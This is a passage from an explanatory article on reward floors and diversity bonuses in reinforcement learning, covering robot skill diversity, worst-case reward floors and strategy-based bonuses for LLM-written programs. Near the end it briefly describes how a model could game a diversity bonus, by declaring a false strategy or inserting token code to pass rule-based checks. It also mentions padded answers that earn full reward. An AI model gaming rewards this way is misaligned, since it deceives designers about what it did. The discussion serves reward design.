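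In simulation, the skills learned to get past a box 20 centimetres high. When the target distance between skills was small, they all took the shortest path and jumped over the box. When it was larger, some went around.

Cheng and colleagues then tried ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for each group at four target distances. Looser floors gave more diversity, as expected, but the groups were not independent, since floors on the task and the regulariser kept the style reward well above its own floor. The regulariser was the hardest to hold at a chosen level. Cheng and colleagues suspect this is because its reward is the product of five terms.

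A floor on the product can also leave slack within a group. A value of 0.8 could mean that all five terms are about 0.96, or that four are perfect and contact with the ground is at 0.8. Since the floor applies to an average over time, the product could even be 1 for four-fifths of the episode and zero for the rest. More groups would close some of these gaps, but would also mean choosing more ratios and keeping more multipliers stable.

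The skills also worked on the real robot, which jumped onto a box or passed it on either side. A motion-capture system supplied the robot's position, and the program was given the box's location. This is good evidence that a skill can meet several floors and still differ usefully from others, but weaker evidence that separate floors prevent harm, because the paper doesn't compare DOMiNiC with a single floor on the combined reward or give failure rates on the hardware. Like a single floor, separate floors also don't constrain unmeasured behaviour. The robot could have met every floor while dragging a leg if none of the groups had covered contact with the ground.

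### Floors on the worst episodes

A floor can apply to bad episodes instead of the average. One version requires every episode, or a stated share of them, to reach a minimum task reward. Another sets a minimum for the conditional value at risk, here the average task reward over the worst 10 per cent of episodes.

In the three-policy example, a floor of 6 on the worst 10 per cent of episodes excludes the 60/40 mixture, whose worst episodes all earn zero. Policy B meets the floor because it earns 6 in every episode, and it is the most diverse choice that does. Its diversity return is 3, compared with the mixture's 3.2, so the stricter floor reduces diversity only slightly.

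A requirement that every episode succeed is often impossible to meet. A robot may slip even when its policy is sound, and Pan and colleagues' exponential solution gives every bad response some probability at any finite μ. Rare failures are also hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one episode in a thousand fails, a designer needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure, and she must repeat the test whenever the policy changes.

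These floors depend on the task reward as much as an average does. Every padded answer to a GSM8K problem earns the full outcome reward, so the worst 10 per cent score as high as the rest.

### Rewarding only the differences that matter

The remaining option is to change the bonus instead of the floor. If the diversity measure ignores irrelevant text, adding such text doesn't increase the bonus, even when the task reward ignores it too.

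*LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) takes this approach for models that write programs to solve optimisation problems. Each response declares its solution strategy, and correct responses earn more if few others in the group use the same one. A second part of the bonus rewards programs that behave unusually when run. Both parts score a strategy or behaviour by the negative logarithm of its frequency. Before normalisation, a strategy used by one response in eight scores about 2.08, while one used by six in eight scores about 0.29.

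A model could game this bonus by declaring a different strategy while keeping the same program, so rule-based checks compare the declared strategy with the content of the response. Adding an unrelated problem to the end of a response would change neither the strategy nor how the program runs. But the checks are simple, and a model might learn to pass them by including just enough of a strategy's typical code.

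This works best where people can name the differences they want. Optimisation has recognisable strategies, and a program's behaviour is easy to record. A designer who wants varied stories has no comparable list of differences, and a measure broad enough to reward an original plot may also reward a paragraph in the wrong language.
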